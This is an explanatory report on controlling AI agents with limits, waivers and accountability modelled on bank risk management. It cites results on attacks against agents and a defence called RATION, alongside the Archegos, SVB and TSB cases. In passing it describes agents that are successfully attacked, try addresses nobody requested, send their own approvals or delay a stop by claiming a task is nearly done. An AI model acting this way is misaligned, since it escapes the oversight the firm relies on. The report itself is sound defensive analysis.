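| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
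| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

When nobody attacked, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, with changes ranging from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. A cruder defence that removed tools cut the share of attacks that succeeded on DTap to 11.2 per cent, but the agent then completed only 27.3 per cent of its tasks under attack. Few managers would keep an agent that failed so often, and some would probably switch the defence off.

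Most of the protection came from simple limits. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions, derived from the user's request, reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7 to 22.4 per cent. Adding limits on totals lowered it to 9.1 per cent, and adding the allow-list lowered it to 5.9 per cent. The learned thresholds lowered it to 1.4 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6 to 57.3 per cent. On the telecoms part of DTap, the thresholds didn't reduce attacks further. A firm with little time should start with allow-lists and limits on single actions and totals.

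RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, the user asked agents to visit a web address that didn't exist. Without a defence, agents responded unsafely in 83.3 per cent of runs, for example by trying addresses that nobody had asked them to visit. The rate fell to zero with RATION and to 25 per cent with the best competing defence.

The results are less reassuring for an agent that faces determined fraudsters. About one attack in six still succeeded on DTap. Until the researchers also protected the descriptions of the agent's tools from tampering, attacks adapted to RATION succeeded up to 15.7 per cent of the time on DTap's telecoms tasks, compared with 6.4 per cent for ordinary attacks. All the tests took place in simulated environments.

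A threshold based on past work also reflects what is usual, which may differ from what the board will tolerate. If the refund agent had been overpaying customers all year, its history would make overpayment look normal. The $40,000 limit avoids this problem because the retailer derived it from the loss it could accept.

A 95th-percentile threshold will also interrupt a good deal of ordinary work. At 548 claims a day, about 27 would exceed any one threshold even if nothing were wrong. RATION prompts the agent itself to reconsider, which takes no staff time. If the retailer sent those claims to a clerk instead, it would need to know how carefully the clerk would check them.

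### How much a person's approval adds

Financial regulators have become less confident in human approval. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought retaining overall accountability was more important than human approval. The following month, the FSB warned in a consultation text that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (quoted in The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). For agents, the FSB favours "human-in-command", in which people set an agent's level of autonomy and its boundaries without approving each decision. The Asian Banker attributes this preference to the problem of scale.

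If a clerk spent two minutes checking each of the refund agent's 548 daily claims, the checks would take more than 18 hours a day, and the retailer might as well let clerks decide the claims. If the clerk checked only claims above $200, and one claim in twenty was that large, the work would take less than an hour a day.

People can also approve an agent's rules instead of its individual decisions. The Asian Banker describes a large bank, one of the FSB's case studies, whose systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An agent proposes new detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each one before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank credits the system with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20 per cent in the first half of its 2026 financial year. Other changes may have contributed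 to that fall, and the case doesn't show how many bad rules the analysts caught. But analysts can test a rule on past transactions before approving it, and they have far fewer rules than transactions to review.

People nearly always say yes when an agent asks permission for each action. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the company published a month earlier, found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That approach suits software better than payments, because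 a programmer can often undo a change.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer rejects 9 of the harmful requests and, out of caution, 61 of the others. A careless reviewer rejects 70 at random. Both approve 93 per cent of requests, but the careless reviewer stops, on average, fewer than one of the harmful ones.

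The Financial Stability Board advises firms to analyse patterns in reviewers' decisions and to investigate when someone consistently approves an agent's recommendations unchanged, which it calls rubber-stamping. It also advises them to investigate patterns of rejection that suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The Board says reviewers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it recommends rewarding staff for the quality of their checks. A clerk judged only on claims cleared per hour has an incentive to approve recommendations without checking them.

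Looking at patterns in the clerk's decisions would expose a clerk who approves everything, but not a bored one who rejects claims at random. To measure how many false claims the clerk misses, the manager can mix invented ones in with the real claims and block their payment separately. If the clerk approves 8 out of 20, the check misses about 40 per cent of false claims of that kind. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, and the invented claims must be as convincing as real fraud. The manager can still use the result to set the cap, but couldn't set it from a statement that "a human reviews large refunds".

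A second clerk adds little if they see the first clerk's approval and trust it. The same is true of a second agent that accepts the same false claims as the first. The payment system can hide the first clerk's decision until the second has made theirs.

The retailer would do best to save these checks for decisions that are rare, expensive or hard to reverse, such as a refund above $500 or a change to the agent's own limits. The system should also refuse by default, so that an unanswered request doesn't go through. If a customer claims $700 at three in the morning, the payment waits until a clerk arrives, and the delay does the retailer very little harm.

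## Handling breaches and requests for higher limits

Suppose the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, and by four o'clock on Saturday afternoon the refund agent has reached its daily limit of $40,000 and the payment system stops it. The refund manager can hand the remaining claims to clerks, which reduces the agent's exposure; ask for a waiver, which is a recorded permission to exceed the limit until Monday; ask for a permanently higher limit; or argue that kettle refunds shouldn't count towards the total because the firm owes them anyway.

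Any of these options could be reasonable, but only handing the claims to clerks reduces how much the agent can lose. It is also the most trouble, so the retailer should decide the rules before a Saturday like this one.

### Who must report and who must act

Under the Financial Stability Board's Principles of 2013, reports of a breach pass from the head of the business to the chief risk officer and, if the breach is serious enough, to the board. The Principles also require heads of business, the finance chief, the chief risk officer and the chief executive to manage large exposures in good time and reduce them where necessary. This duty covers exposures that are close to a limit as well as those above it.

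The finance chief must also report any breach that would endanger the firm's finances to the chief executive and, if appropriate, the board. They can therefore still learn of such a breach if the chief risk officer doesn't report it. Heads of business must not interfere with the chief risk officer's independent work. The board holds the chief executive accountable for handling breaches promptly.

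The Principles use words such as "promptly" and "timely" instead of setting deadlines, and they leave each firm to decide when a breach is "material" or "serious". A manager can comply with the wording for months while only reporting a breach, discussing it and agreeing that action is needed.

### Reducing the exposure

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion after Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated the loss for a committee of four Credit Suisse directors, who published the findings in the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

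Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos when a share rose and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. Archegos left a deposit, called margin, and if it couldn't pay, the bank would bear any fall in the shares beyond that margin. In 2019 Archegos asked for easier terms, and the bank cut its standard margin on swaps from an average of 20 per cent of their value to 7.5 per cent.

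The bank's credit-risk staff, who were independent of the business, had set two limits. The limit on potential exposure, the most the bank would expect to lose in a default outside the worst 5 per cent of cases, was $20 million. The limit on losses in a hypothetical market crash was $250 million. By August 2020, potential exposure was almost $530 million, and the loss projected for a crash was nearly three and a half times its limit.

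Staff knew about both breaches, but neither limit blocked a trade. The traders left credit risk to a team within the business and didn't check the limits before dealing. The bank had the right to demand more margin at three days' notice, but it mostly asked Archegos to add bets against the whole stock market. These bets gave little protection against a fall in the share prices of the few companies Archegos had chosen, and they gave Archegos a basis for enlarging its positions.

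A new committee of senior executives discussed Archegos in September 2020. It asked the credit-risk staff to report any changes and bring Archegos back for discussion at a later meeting, but set no deadline, and nearly six months passed before that meeting. In February 2021 software engineers calculated that the margin rules for Archegos's other account would require another $3 billion. The head of the business's own risk team, who had previously covered Archegos in a sales role, asked for a less demanding proposal. The new version required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored it.

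On 8 March the committee decided to ask for $250 million if the talks made no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of spare margin to Archegos, and both the business and the credit-risk staff approved this. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer couldn't recall hearing of Archegos before 24 March, two days before the bank declared it in default. The chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated" (Fortune, 2021).

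The investigators found that managers had avoided difficult conversations because they feared losing the client. When the credit-risk staff suggested asking for $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The directors declined to speculate about how much money earlier action would have saved.

At Credit Suisse, someone had to upset a valued client to reduce the exposure, and the client could keep trading until they did. A retailer can avoid this problem with its agents by making the reduction automatic. When the refund agent breaches a limit, the payment system returns it to a lower level of autonomy, where it might be unable to pay more than $50 or might only recommend payments for clerks to make. The agent stays at that level until a named person decides otherwise, even if everybody ignores the alert.

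After the default, Credit Suisse began introducing a rule that staff report breaches of the potential-exposure limit above $10 million to the executive board, and then to the board's risk committee, if they remained unresolved after five days. The retailer couldn't safely copy this rule for an agent that was still running. An agent that paid $500 on each of 548 claims a day would lose $1.37 million in five days if nothing else stopped it, more than the $1.2 million the retailer can bear in one incident. If the software has already restricted the agent, people have time to decide how to handle the breach.

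The retailer might set these deadlines:

| Event | Automatic response | Who must act, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds reach $32,000 in a day | Alert | Refund manager checks within an hour during working hours |
| Refunds reach $40,000 in a day | Agent can only recommend payments | Refund manager explains the cause within four working hours |
| The agent pays more than its cap on a claim | Cap falls to $50 | Refund manager confirms or dismisses the alert within two working hours and tells the finance chief the same day |
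| Nobody has found the cause after two working days | Agent can only recommend payments | Finance chief takes over the investigation |
| The problem continues after five working days, or losses pass $50,000 | Agent loses all access | Chief executive decides what to do and tells the directors within a day |
| An agent irrecoverably deletes customer data | All agents lose permission to delete | Chief executive responds at once and tells the directors within a day |

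The figures are invented, and a firm with faster agents would need shorter deadlines. The software should send each report automatically when a deadline passes. Otherwise the report depends on the person who missed the deadline, who has the most reason to delay it.

The reduction also has to address the cause of the breach. The market bets at Credit Suisse did not. If fraudsters are making false claims of about $450, a $50 cap blocks those claims, whereas extra checks on refunds below $50 would look like action without stopping the fraud.

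### Granting a waiver

In 2017 Credit Suisse dropped a demand for extra margin from Archegos on condition that Archegos's combined bets didn't lean more than 75 per cent in one direction. Archegos exceeded that limit several times over the next few years. The bank gave it a grace period each time, with at least one lasting five months. Archegos generally came back under the limit and later exceeded it again.

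In autumn 2020 the business and the credit-risk staff twice asked for a temporary increase in the limit on crash losses at one of Credit Suisse's British companies. The credit-risk staff argued that Archegos was an important client and that a sudden demand for margin could cause "irreversible damage to the client relationship". A senior risk officer in Britain approved the increase without comment. The officer was independent of the business, but the request relied on the business's own reasons, and Credit Suisse found no sign that anyone involved had challenged them.

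A waiver for an agent should state which limit it relaxes, by how much, why and until when. For the recalled kettle, the finance chief might allow the agent to pay up to $60,000 a day until midnight on Sunday, with everything above $40,000 reserved for kettles. This adds at most $40,000 to the possible loss over the two days. The payment system should automatically restore the old limit at midnight, since a waiver that somebody has to remember to end can easily become permanent.

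Nobody should approve a waiver for their own project. The refund manager's department saves money when the agent handles more claims, so the manager can request a waiver but not grant one. The finance chief shouldn't decide on a waiver for the finance team's fraud-scoring program. In a very small firm, where everybody works for one owner, a non-executive director or an outside accountant could approve waivers. The system should accept approvals only from the accounts of named people, in case an agent sends its own approval to finish a task.

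Approvers need a weekend rota, and some requests will have to wait because nobody is available. On the Saturday of the recall, clerks could handle the claims in the meantime, or customers could wait until Sunday for their kettle refunds.

The breach should stay on the record while the waiver is in force. A request for a second extension should go to someone more senior than the person who granted the first. If the manager needs three waivers in three months, either the limit no longer suits the business or the agent has a lasting fault, and the retailer should find out which.

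### Raising the limit

Firms sometimes have good reasons to raise a limit. The Financial Stability Board accepts a higher limit for one business if the whole firm stays within its agreed risk appetite. To stay within it, the firm can reduce risk in another business, move unused allowance from elsewhere or increase the amount of risk it can bear. Anyone who asks for a higher limit should therefore be able to show where the extra allowance comes from.

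In January 2021 Credit Suisse lowered its credit rating for Archegos because of the client's concentrated bets, growing debt and uneven results. At the same time, the credit-risk staff recommended raising the potential-exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed at most $10 million for a client with the new rating, so the increase needed an exception, which the investment bank's chief risk officer signed. The staff also raised the crash-loss limit from $250 million to $500 million.

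JPMorgan Chase raised a limit for similar reasons in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. In January the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its limit on value-at-risk. Senior executives approved a temporary increase from $125 million to $140 million while the office prepared a new way to measure the same risk. Between January and April, the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times. Staff reported the breaches, but a breach didn't oblige the traders to shrink their positions.

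A request to raise an agent's limit is often a request for more autonomy, and the retailer should ask for evidence before agreeing. Suppose the refund manager wants the agent to decide 400,000 claims a year instead of 200,000, with the cap still at $500 per claim. The test of 3,000 clean claims supports an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent. At that rate the agent could make 400 wrong payments, which at $500 each would cost $200,000, twice its share of the board's tolerance. The finance chief can't cover the extra $100,000 from the unallocated reserve, which is only $80,000.

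The manager could halve the cap to $250, or show that the error rate is at most half as high. By the 3/n rule, an upper bound of 0.05 per cent takes 6,000 claims without a harmful error:

400,000 claims × 0.05% × $500 = $100,000

Clerks could check 300 randomly chosen live payments a week, which would take ten hours a week for 20 weeks. They would also have to keep deciding the other 200,000 claims a year by hand until the agent qualified. At two minutes each, that would take about 2,560 hours over the 20 weeks, compared with 200 hours for the checks. Checking 600 payments a week would take the same 200 hours in total but finish in ten weeks, which would save about 1,280 hours of deciding claims by hand. But ten weeks may not include a busy season.

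The manager should fix the number of checks in advance, because someone who can stop when the results look good, or start again after a bad week, will eventually get a clean run by luck. If the clerks find one wrong payment among the 6,000, a bound of 0.05 per cent requires roughly 9,500 checks in total, with no second error. A plan that allows this extension needs slightly more checks than that, because it gives the agent two chances to pass.

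An agent that has only made recommendations can also build up a record, but a high approval rate from clerks is weak evidence. For the claims that count towards the record, a clerk should decide first, without seeing the agent's recommendation.

A low error rate isn't enough on its own, because it shows how often the agent fails and not whether staff can limit the damage. Before the retailer raises the agent's autonomy, it should also check that:

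- the evidence comes from the same model, instructions and tools that the agent will use;
- nobody is still investigating a breach by the agent;
- people have tried to make the agent exceed its limits, and engineers have fixed what they found;
- staff have practised stopping the agent and taking over its work;
- someone outside the project has reviewed the results and approved the change.

The retailer should loosen one control at a time. If it doubled the number of claims, raised the cap and stopped weekend checks in the same week, nobody could tell which change had caused a rise in losses. The payment system should also keep the old settings so that the agent can return to them after a bad weekly sample or a change of model.

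These rules make it much quicker to lower an agent's autonomy than to raise it, so good agents will sometimes spend weeks doing less than they could. For refunds, the delay takes up some clerks' time. It might do more harm in a hospital or an emergency service, which would then have a stronger reason to pay for faster testing.

### Changing how the risk is measured

A firm can also end a breach by measuring the risk differently. In August 2020 the business at Credit Suisse argued that the bank should switch from its "Severe Equity Crash" scenario to a milder one called "Bad Week" when judging Archegos, because Archegos held easily sold shares in large companies and the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit-risk staff agreed, and the bank used "Bad Week" until February 2021, even though Archegos's measured loss was still nearly twice the limit under that scenario.

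Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, changed an assumption about its customers. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and the bank put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. It used a measure called economic value of equity to estimate how much a change in rates would alter the value of what it owned minus what it owed.

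A hypothetical bank holds $100 million of bonds and owes depositors $90 million, which leaves $10 million of equity. If rates rise by one percentage point, its bonds lose about $5 million. But its low-interest deposits become more valuable to it, and the gain is larger the longer depositors leave their money there. The bank's estimate of its overall loss therefore depends heavily on how long it assumes they will stay.

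| Assumed average stay of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain from cheap deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $5.0m | $1.8m | $3.2m |
| Four years | $5.0m | $3.6m | $1.4m |

If the bank's limit were a fall of $2 million, the bank could end the breach without changing its bonds or deposits, just by assuming that depositors would stay for four years instead of two.

Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in April 2022, when it began assuming that deposits would stay longer, after a study by a consultant and its own analysts. The bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the April 2023 review by the US Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor. The reviewers thought the new assumption was poorly supported, because many deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and depositors tend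 to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly.

The change made the breach disappear for a time but did not reduce the bank's risk. From March to July the bank also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Depositors then began moving to accounts that paid interest, and the bank breached the limit again.

The limit existed throughout, but the bank had left it out of its board's risk appetite statement, which covered only the effect on short-term interest income if rates fell by one percentage point over a year. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the review, found no evidence that the full board knew they had lasted for years. The bank's policy had no rule for reporting long-running breaches.

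The supervisors were also slow to act. Examiners saw breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and a report for the last quarter of 2021 also included one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The supervisors didn't issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. The run had several causes, including the bank's reliance on large uninsured deposits, but the changed assumption had removed one reason to reduce interest-rate risk while there was still time.

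At the end of January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office began using a new model that cut its value-at-risk figure by about half. The office had developed the model itself and ran it partly through spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The bank's independent model reviewers approved it on condition that the office correct certain weaknesses, but they let the new figure replace the old one before the corrections were finished. The bank returned to the old model in May, after the losses had grown.

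Sometimes the old measure is bad. After Credit Suisse changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, staff doubted the figures for every client and paid less attention to breaches. They had some reason for doubt, because the calculation put potential exposure to Archegos near zero three weeks before the default. But the bank kept a limit that few people trusted instead of replacing it with a better one. AI companies have to make similar judgements when they revise the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

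The refund manager might propose no longer counting wrong payments below $20 as errors, because a clerk would have paid those claims as goodwill. The measured error rate might then fall from 0.2 to 0.07 per cent, even though the agent would have decided every claim the same way. The manager could be right about the goodwill, but the retailer needs a way to judge the proposal that doesn't depend on how convenient the lower rate would be.

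Someone outside the project should review the change and see how many past breaches it would erase. The retailer should then calculate the old and new measures on the same claims for long enough to include some serious errors. Until the reviewer accepts the new measure, the agent must stay within its limits on both. If the old measure is plainly faulty and keeps stopping the agent, the finance chief can grant a waiver in the meantime. Unlike a new formula, a waiver leaves the breach on the record and has an end date.

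The way errors are measured can also change without anyone requesting it. If the retailer uses an AI model to look for wrong refunds and the supplier updates that model, the measured error rate may fall because the new version misses more of them. Before treating the fall as an improvement, staff should run both versions on the same claims, which clerks have already decided, and compare the results.

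### One breach from alert to decision

In October, the retailer's risk staff install a program that adds up refunds by order. The next day, it finds that the agent approved two refunds on one order, $420 for a coat and $390 for a pair of boots, twelve minutes apart. The refunds total $810, but the payment system accepted both because it compared each one separately with the $500 cap.

The system immediately lowers the cap to $50 per order and blocks the two payments, which are still in their one-day waiting period. About one claim in ten is for more than $50, so clerks now have about 55 extra claims a day to decide, which takes a little under two hours.

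By four o'clock the refund manager has confirmed that the alert is genuine and told the finance chief. A search of the previous 90 days finds 38 orders on which the agent paid more than $500 in several parts, totalling $27,000. The clerks check them all on Wednesday morning. In 29 cases the customer had returned several items. The other nine claims were false and cost $6,300.

Seven of the nine false claims came in the last two weeks, when the agent handled about 7,700 claims. This trick alone produced an error rate of about 0.09 per cent in that period, close to the 0.1 per cent the retailer used to set the $500 cap. Fraudsters may have started sharing it.

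On Wednesday afternoon the manager asks the finance chief to apply the cap to each item instead of each order. The manager argues that most of the customers were honest and that the payment system has always worked this way. This is a request to change the measure, so the risk staff compare the two versions. Over the 90 days, the retailer had 38 breaches with the cap on each order and would have had none with the cap on each item. But the per-item cap would let the agent pay $5,000 on a false claim for ten items. The finance chief refuses because the retailer's loss estimate assumes that no wrong claim costs more than $500.

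The manager then asks for a cap of $1,000 an order. Two hundred wrong claims could then cost $200,000, which is more than the retailer can accept. Finally, the manager asks for a two-week waiver so that the agent can keep its old settings while engineers correct the payment system. The finance chief refuses this too, because the false claims are increasing and the lower cap takes up less than two hours of clerks' time a day.

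On Thursday the engineers change the payment system so that it adds up all refunds on an order before comparing the total with the cap. A colleague from another team submits 50 split claims to a test copy, and the system sends every one above $500 to a clerk. This test is enough because the fix is ordinary software that does a sum and doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. On Friday morning the finance chief restores the cap to $500 an order. Genuine claims above that amount now go to a clerk, who can expect fewer than one every two days.

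The $6,300 loss is about 6 per cent of the agent's yearly allowance, so the directors read about it in their regular report. The finance chief also asks whether other limits have the same gap. Credit Suisse had lost $214 million in March 2020 when another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted after staff had paid too little attention to its breaches. The bank then looked for similar clients only in the business that had dealt with Malachite, and Archegos was a client of a different one. The retailer finds that its customer-records agent can change at most ten records with one command but can give any number of commands, so the engineers add a limit on the daily total.

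### When a stop does harm

Automatic stops can themselves cause damage. Suppose one of the retailer's software agents is moving 200,000 customers' records from an old database to a new one, and it breaches its error limit after 80,000. If the system immediately withdraws the agent's access, some records may be incomplete in both databases. The website might then reject orders from thousands of customers, even though the errors that caused the stop might have affected only a few dozen.

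In February 2021 the Credit Suisse analyst who covered Archegos had a similar worry, that other banks held the same positions and Archegos might have to sell if they all raised their margins. A cautious manager could have found reasons to delay at any point, but each delay made the problem worse and the next decision harder. Archegos's positions at the bank grew from $9.5 billion in September 2020 to about $21 billion in March 2021. Archegos had once estimated that it could sell its whole portfolio within a few days, but by January 2021 its estimate was between two weeks and a month.

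The retailer can avoid most of the danger by planning the stop before the work begins. Its engineers could divide the migration into 200 batches of 1,000 customers. For each batch, the agent copies the records and an ordinary program checks the copies. The website starts using the new database for those customers only after that check. The old records stay in place until the migration is over. When the agent breaches a limit, it finishes or cancels the current batch and can't start another. Customers can still place orders, and letting the agent finish the batch puts at most 1,000 more records at risk.

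Some breaches require an immediate stop, even in the middle of a batch. If the agent is sending customers' addresses to a stranger, finishing the batch would do more harm than leaving the database broken. The engineers should decide which breaches require this before the migration starts, and write them into the software that controls the agent's access. If they left the choice to the agent, it could put off a stop by reporting that it had nearly finished. Staff also need a tested program that can return customers to the old database without the agent's help.

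Some jobs, such as an urgent repair to a payment system that is already failing, have no safe place to stop. An agent doing such a job has more autonomy than its grade in the inventory indicates, because nobody can safely interrupt it. An engineer should either approve each step and be ready to take over, or do the work without an agent.

The retailer should also record how much it costs each time a limit stops the agent. If a false alarm costs $2,000 in lost sales and overtime and happens ten times a year, the $20,000 counts towards the board's $600,000 ceiling. A manager who thinks a limit stops the agent too often can then use those figures to request a higher limit.

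## Assigning responsibility and independent checks

The retailer's rules assign duties to the refund manager, the finance chief and the chief executive when the refund agent breaches a limit. But the agent could overpay customers for three months without breaching any limit. The refund manager could then blame the engineers, the engineers could blame the company that supplied the model, and the finance chief could point out that nobody reported a breach. Banks try to prevent such disputes by writing down who is responsible for each risk and having other people check how it is managed.

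### The three lines in a bank

Banks commonly divide the work into three lines. The first line, such as the head of the currency desk in the invented bank, takes the risk and is responsible for it. The second line is the chief risk officer's staff, who measure the same risk independently and can object to it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

The Financial Stability Board's 2013 Principles set out separate duties for each senior role. The last column shows how some of these duties apply to the currency desk's £2 million limit.

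| Role | Main duties | For the currency desk |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approve the risk appetite; obtain an independent assessment of whether the system works | Ask why the desk has gone over its limit |
| Chief executive | Have the appetite turned into limits; pay for enough risk staff, auditors and computer systems | Check that the desk's profit target is achievable within £2 million |
| Finance chief | Build the risk appetite into budgets and pay | Make the traders' bonuses depend partly on staying within the limit |
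| Chief risk officer | Agree limits with the chief executive and finance chief; make sure the measurements are sound | Calculate the desk's risk without relying on its own figures |
| Head of the business | Answer for the unit's risk; put controls in place | Keep the desk below £2 million |
| Internal audit | Test the limits, the measurements and the reporting of breaches | Pick a past breach and trace who heard of it and what they did |

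This arrangement works only if the people in each line form their own view. When Credit Suisse's credit-risk staff supported a higher limit for Archegos, they repeated the business's worry about upsetting the client, so the bank had only one assessment of the risk. Extra lines can also make people less careful, because a trader may expect the risk staff to catch a mistake while the risk staff expect the auditors to.

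The Financial Stability Board also wants the framework to cover systems outside the firm's direct control, including those of outsourcing suppliers. A bank therefore has to apply the same three lines of defence to an agent it buys as to one it builds.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the crisis, Britain went further and made a named person responsible for each important area of a bank. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming they hadn't known about a problem, or that a committee had made the decision. The resulting Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016, and Britain later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

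Under the regime, a bank divides its activities among its senior managers and gives each of them a written *statement of responsibilities*. It also draws up a map of the whole firm, which makes it easier to see if an area has no owner. The regulators must approve each senior manager before the person starts.

If the bank later breaks a rule, the regulators identify the manager responsible for that activity at the time. They can penalise the manager, including with a fine or a ban, if they show that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that requirement before it took effect.

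A manager who set sensible limits, asked for evidence and acted on warnings therefore has a defence against liability, even if customers suffered. This gives managers a reason to keep records of their decisions, though it may tempt them to produce paperwork for its own sake.

The regime has no post specifically for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that regulators told a parliamentary committee they didn't need one, and expects the focus in many firms to be on the head of operations, whose job normally includes technology. The person responsible for an agent could then be someone who keeps its servers running but has no say in how much it pays customers.

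### TSB and its supplier

The nearest case to an agent bought from a supplier is a system failure at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 the bank moved to a new computer system. SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, had built the system and was responsible for running it. The customers' data moved successfully, but the system immediately began to fail, disrupting branches, telephone banking, the website and the app. TSB didn't return to normal until December. In 2022 regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. By then it had paid customers £32.7 million in compensation.

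In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly. TSB should have formally reassessed its supplier SABIS's ability to do the work as the project went on, and obtained better assurance that SABIS was ready before TSB moved its customers to the new IT platform. The fine would have been £116,600 if Abarca hadn't agreed to settle.

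The PRA required Abarca to find out whether TSB could rely on SABIS, and the supplier's statement that it was ready wasn't enough. A retailer that buys an agent has less access to its supplier than TSB had to SABIS, which was in the same group. It probably can't inspect the model or question the people who trained it, but it can test the agent on the retailer's own refund claims, which the supplier has never seen.

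### Evidence that the regime changes behaviour

The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, partly through surveys and interviews. About 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said it was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the firms were answering their own supervisor and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Banks had also changed their pay rules and risk controls since the crisis, so it is hard to tell which change made managers more careful.

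Regulators have fined very few senior managers, so the fines don't resolve the matter. The small number might mean the regime deters misconduct, or that regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. Abarca's fine was about one six-hundredth of TSB's, but a fine and a public finding can harm a person's career far out of proportion to the amount.

Firms have complained about slow approvals and too much paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators consulted on reforms, and the government said it wanted to halve the burden on firms. The proposals included fewer posts that need approval in advance and more time to send in updated statements of responsibilities. They left the test of reasonable steps in place. The extra time may be harmless when a manager's duties change slightly, but an agent can get a new model, new tools and a new owner within a few weeks.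 A firm should therefore keep its own record of who answers for an agent up to date, even when the regulator allows longer to report a change.

### Commonwealth Bank's unowned risks

APRA's 2018 inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, shows how a firm can have a risk appetite and still ignore it. APRA set up the inquiry in 2017, after the country's financial intelligence agency sued the bank over its money laundering controls. Among other things, the bank had failed for almost three years to send the agency required reports on large cash deposits made through its machines. The bank filed more than 53,000 reports late and blamed most of them on a coding error. In 2018 it agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty.

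The inquiry found that operational risk, which covers failures of systems, staff and procedures, had been outside the bank's stated risk appetite for long periods. The bank's reports showed this, but its directors and executives tolerated it. Years of high profits had made them complacent about risks that didn't show up in the financial results.

The panel also found that responsibility was unclear, starting with the most senior executives. Several people helped manage a major risk, but nobody was clearly accountable for it. Decisions went through committees that valued agreement over speed. Internal auditors had repeatedly criticised the money laundering controls, and the board's audit committee hadn't pressed the responsible executives hard enough to fix them.

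Poor risk management had also made little difference to senior executives' pay until the money laundering case became public. Under the 2013 Principles, boards should use pay to encourage executives to stay within the risk appetite, and Commonwealth Bank illustrates why. If an executive receives a full bonus in a year when operational risk is above the agreed level, other executives will conclude that the level doesn't matter much.

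APRA made the bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. An outside reviewer reported regularly on whether the bank was carrying out its improvement plan. APRA removed the last of the extra capital requirement in 2022. The requirement gave the executives a financial reason to finish the work, and the reviewer's reports meant that APRA didn't have to rely on the bank's own account of its progress.

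### What British regulators expect for agents

British regulators have so far applied these existing rules to agents instead of writing new ones. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how British financial firms treat customers. In December 2025, as banks prepared to try agents with customers, Jessica Rusu of the FCA said the regulator would use the Senior Managers Regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

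The Bank of England's *FS2/23* reports that respondents to a 2022 discussion paper thought firms' existing governance and the regime were sufficient for AI. Later, however, TheCityUK, an industry body, told the FCA that its members wanted clarity on how the rules apply when a service depends on a long chain of suppliers, some of them unregulated.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. It drew them from its supervisory work, its contact with the industry and the schemes in which it helps firms test AI, according to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). The guidance covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). In it, the FCA also warns about "overreliance" on AI providers, which is the main point of O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about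 ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026). TSB's experience with SABIS is an example of this risk.

BCLP lawyer David Rundle complained that the guidance shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). That uncertainty matters more under the Senior Managers Regime than under a detailed rulebook, because a manager has to guess which steps a regulator will later consider reasonable. Other lawyers expect the FCA to take action over AI failings it found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If it does, managers will probably learn more from its decisions than from the examples.

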